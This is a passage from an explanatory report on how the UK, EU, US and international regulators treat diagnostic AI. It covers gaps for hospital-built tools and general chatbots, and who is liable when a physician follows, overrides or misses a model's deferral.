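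| Small supervised launch | No general requirement | No general requirement, but hospitals must assign trained overseers from August 2028 |
| Controlled trial | Rare for cleared devices | Studies on patients mainly for the highest class, not necessarily randomised |

### The United Kingdom and the international principles

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 rules based on older EU law. Much diagnostic software falls into the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance. The regulator, the MHRA, has long planned to move more of it into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. At an industry conference in October 2026, British and American officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI, as RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports.

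The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. One is that makers should assess how well clinicians and the AI perform together in the intended setting, not just how well the model performs alone. Makers should also use test data independent of the training data, give users clear information, and monitor the system after launch. The principles are not binding, but the one on clinicians and AI working together is the closest that international regulators have come to requiring the third stage of evidence.

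### What falls between the rules

**Tools built by hospitals.** COMPOSER's developers built the alarm at the university whose emergency departments used it, and many hospitals train their own models. US device registration rules exempt licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice, but it is unclear how far this exemption covers a large hospital group running its own AI. EU device rules let a hospital make and use its own device under conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs and that the hospital doesn't pass the device to another organisation. Because such a device doesn't need assessment by a notified body, it may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

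**General chatbots.** A chatbot that its maker does not market for medical use is generally not a medical device, even if physicians ask it about patients. The maker has no duty to show that its diagnoses are accurate or that it indicates when it is uncertain. This can change if someone gives the chatbot a medical purpose. Under the AI Act, a hospital that adapts a general system for a high-risk use can take on the maker's duties. In the United States, FDA guidance still treats software as a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. This would be a problem for many chatbots sold for diagnosis.

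The FDA reviews the device and its label, while the hospital decides who receives the cases the device defers, how quickly they must respond and what happens if they don't. Two hospitals could buy the same cleared product and give deferred patients very different care without either breaking a device rule. The EU will require hospitals to assign competent overseers, which addresses part of this problem, but only from August 2028.

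### Who is liable when the model defers?

A physician's liability usually depends on whether a reasonable physician would have acted the same way in the same circumstances. Courts have had few chances to apply this test to AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found so few American decisions about AI that it studied 51 cases involving software more generally. The middle column of the table therefore applies ordinary negligence principles, and no reported judgment appears to have settled the questions in the last column.

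| The physician | Likely approach | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong output | Relying on software is not a defence in itself. A court would ask whether a careful physician would have noticed the error. | How far a high confidence score excuses the physician |
| Overrode a correct output | The decision is easier to defend if it followed accepted practice and the physician recorded a reason. | Whether ignoring a very accurate model can be negligent in itself |
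| Missed a deferral | A court might compare it with a missed test result, especially if a protocol named the physician as the reviewer. | When responsibility passes to the reviewer, and how the hospital shares it if there were too few staff |

Experiments with members of the public give some idea of how jurors might judge physicians who use AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge physicians in written cases. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted its advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended non-standard care, participants did not judge physicians more favourably for rejecting it.

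In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. The experiment did not include an AI that declined to answer. Jurors might see a deferral as a warning that the physician ignored, or they might excuse a physician who got no help from the AI.

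A hospital's written policies can help or hurt it in a lawsuit. In many American states, a patient's lawyer can use them as evidence of the care that patients should have received. If a protocol requires a review within 15 minutes and the log shows that nobody looked for two hours, the two together would be strong evidence against the hospital. Hospitals therefore have another reason not to set time limits that staff cannot meet.

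Patients may also sue the maker. The US Supreme Court has held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against the makers of high-risk devices, but 510(k) clearance generally does not. Most AI device makers therefore lack that protection. However, US courts disagree about whether software counts as a "product" under liability law.

In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a defective product will not have to prove that the maker was careless, but claims against physicians will still fall under each country's law. Under either system, a maker could argue that a device that deferred made no error. A patient could reply that the device should have answered, or that its message misled the physician. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.
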